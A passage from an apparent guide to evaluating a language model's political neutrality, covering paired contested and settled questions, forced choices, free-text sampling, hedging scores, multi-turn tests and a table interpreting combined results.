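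2. **Pair contested questions with settled ones.** *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) lists five policy areas with a fairly stable expert consensus: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, water fluoridation and vaccination. "Does fluoride in drinking water reduce tooth decay?" needs a direct answer, while "Should our city add fluoride to its water?" can have several. The contested questions should also include topics that are absent from the training data.
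3. **Force a choice.** Each question should appear with the options in both orders, and with the statement reversed. Refusals need their own count.
4. **Collect free text without an instruction.** For each contested question, the developer samples about 20 answers and reports how many take a side, then separately which side those answers take. *Polistemics* (2026), a set of tests for models that relay political information, has a useful question for the remaining answers: does the text merge two opposing stances into one compromise?
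5. **Score the settled questions for accuracy and hedging.** Counting hedging phrases alongside a judge's ratings would help to catch small changes.
6. **Repeat the test with a user who reveals a political opinion.** *The Neutral Mask* warns that signs of a user's partisanship could build up over a conversation and bring partisan text back, so some of these tests should run over several turns.

The combination of results matters more than any single score:

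| Contested answers that take a side | Lean of those answers | Forced choices | Settled questions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Same | Same | Same | The model learned the habit and kept its preferences |
| Fewer | Changed | Changed | Same | The examples may carry a slant, if the control didn't change too |
| Same | Same | Changed | Same | The wording or format may be responsible |
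| Fewer | Any | Any | More hedging | The model learned false balance |

The lean of a model's free-text answers will be the hardest part to measure after successful training, because few answers will still take a side. With 100 contested questions and 20 answers to each, a model that takes a side 10% of the time leaves only 200 answers to analyse. The share of those that favour one side has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, or more if answers to the same question tend to take the same side.
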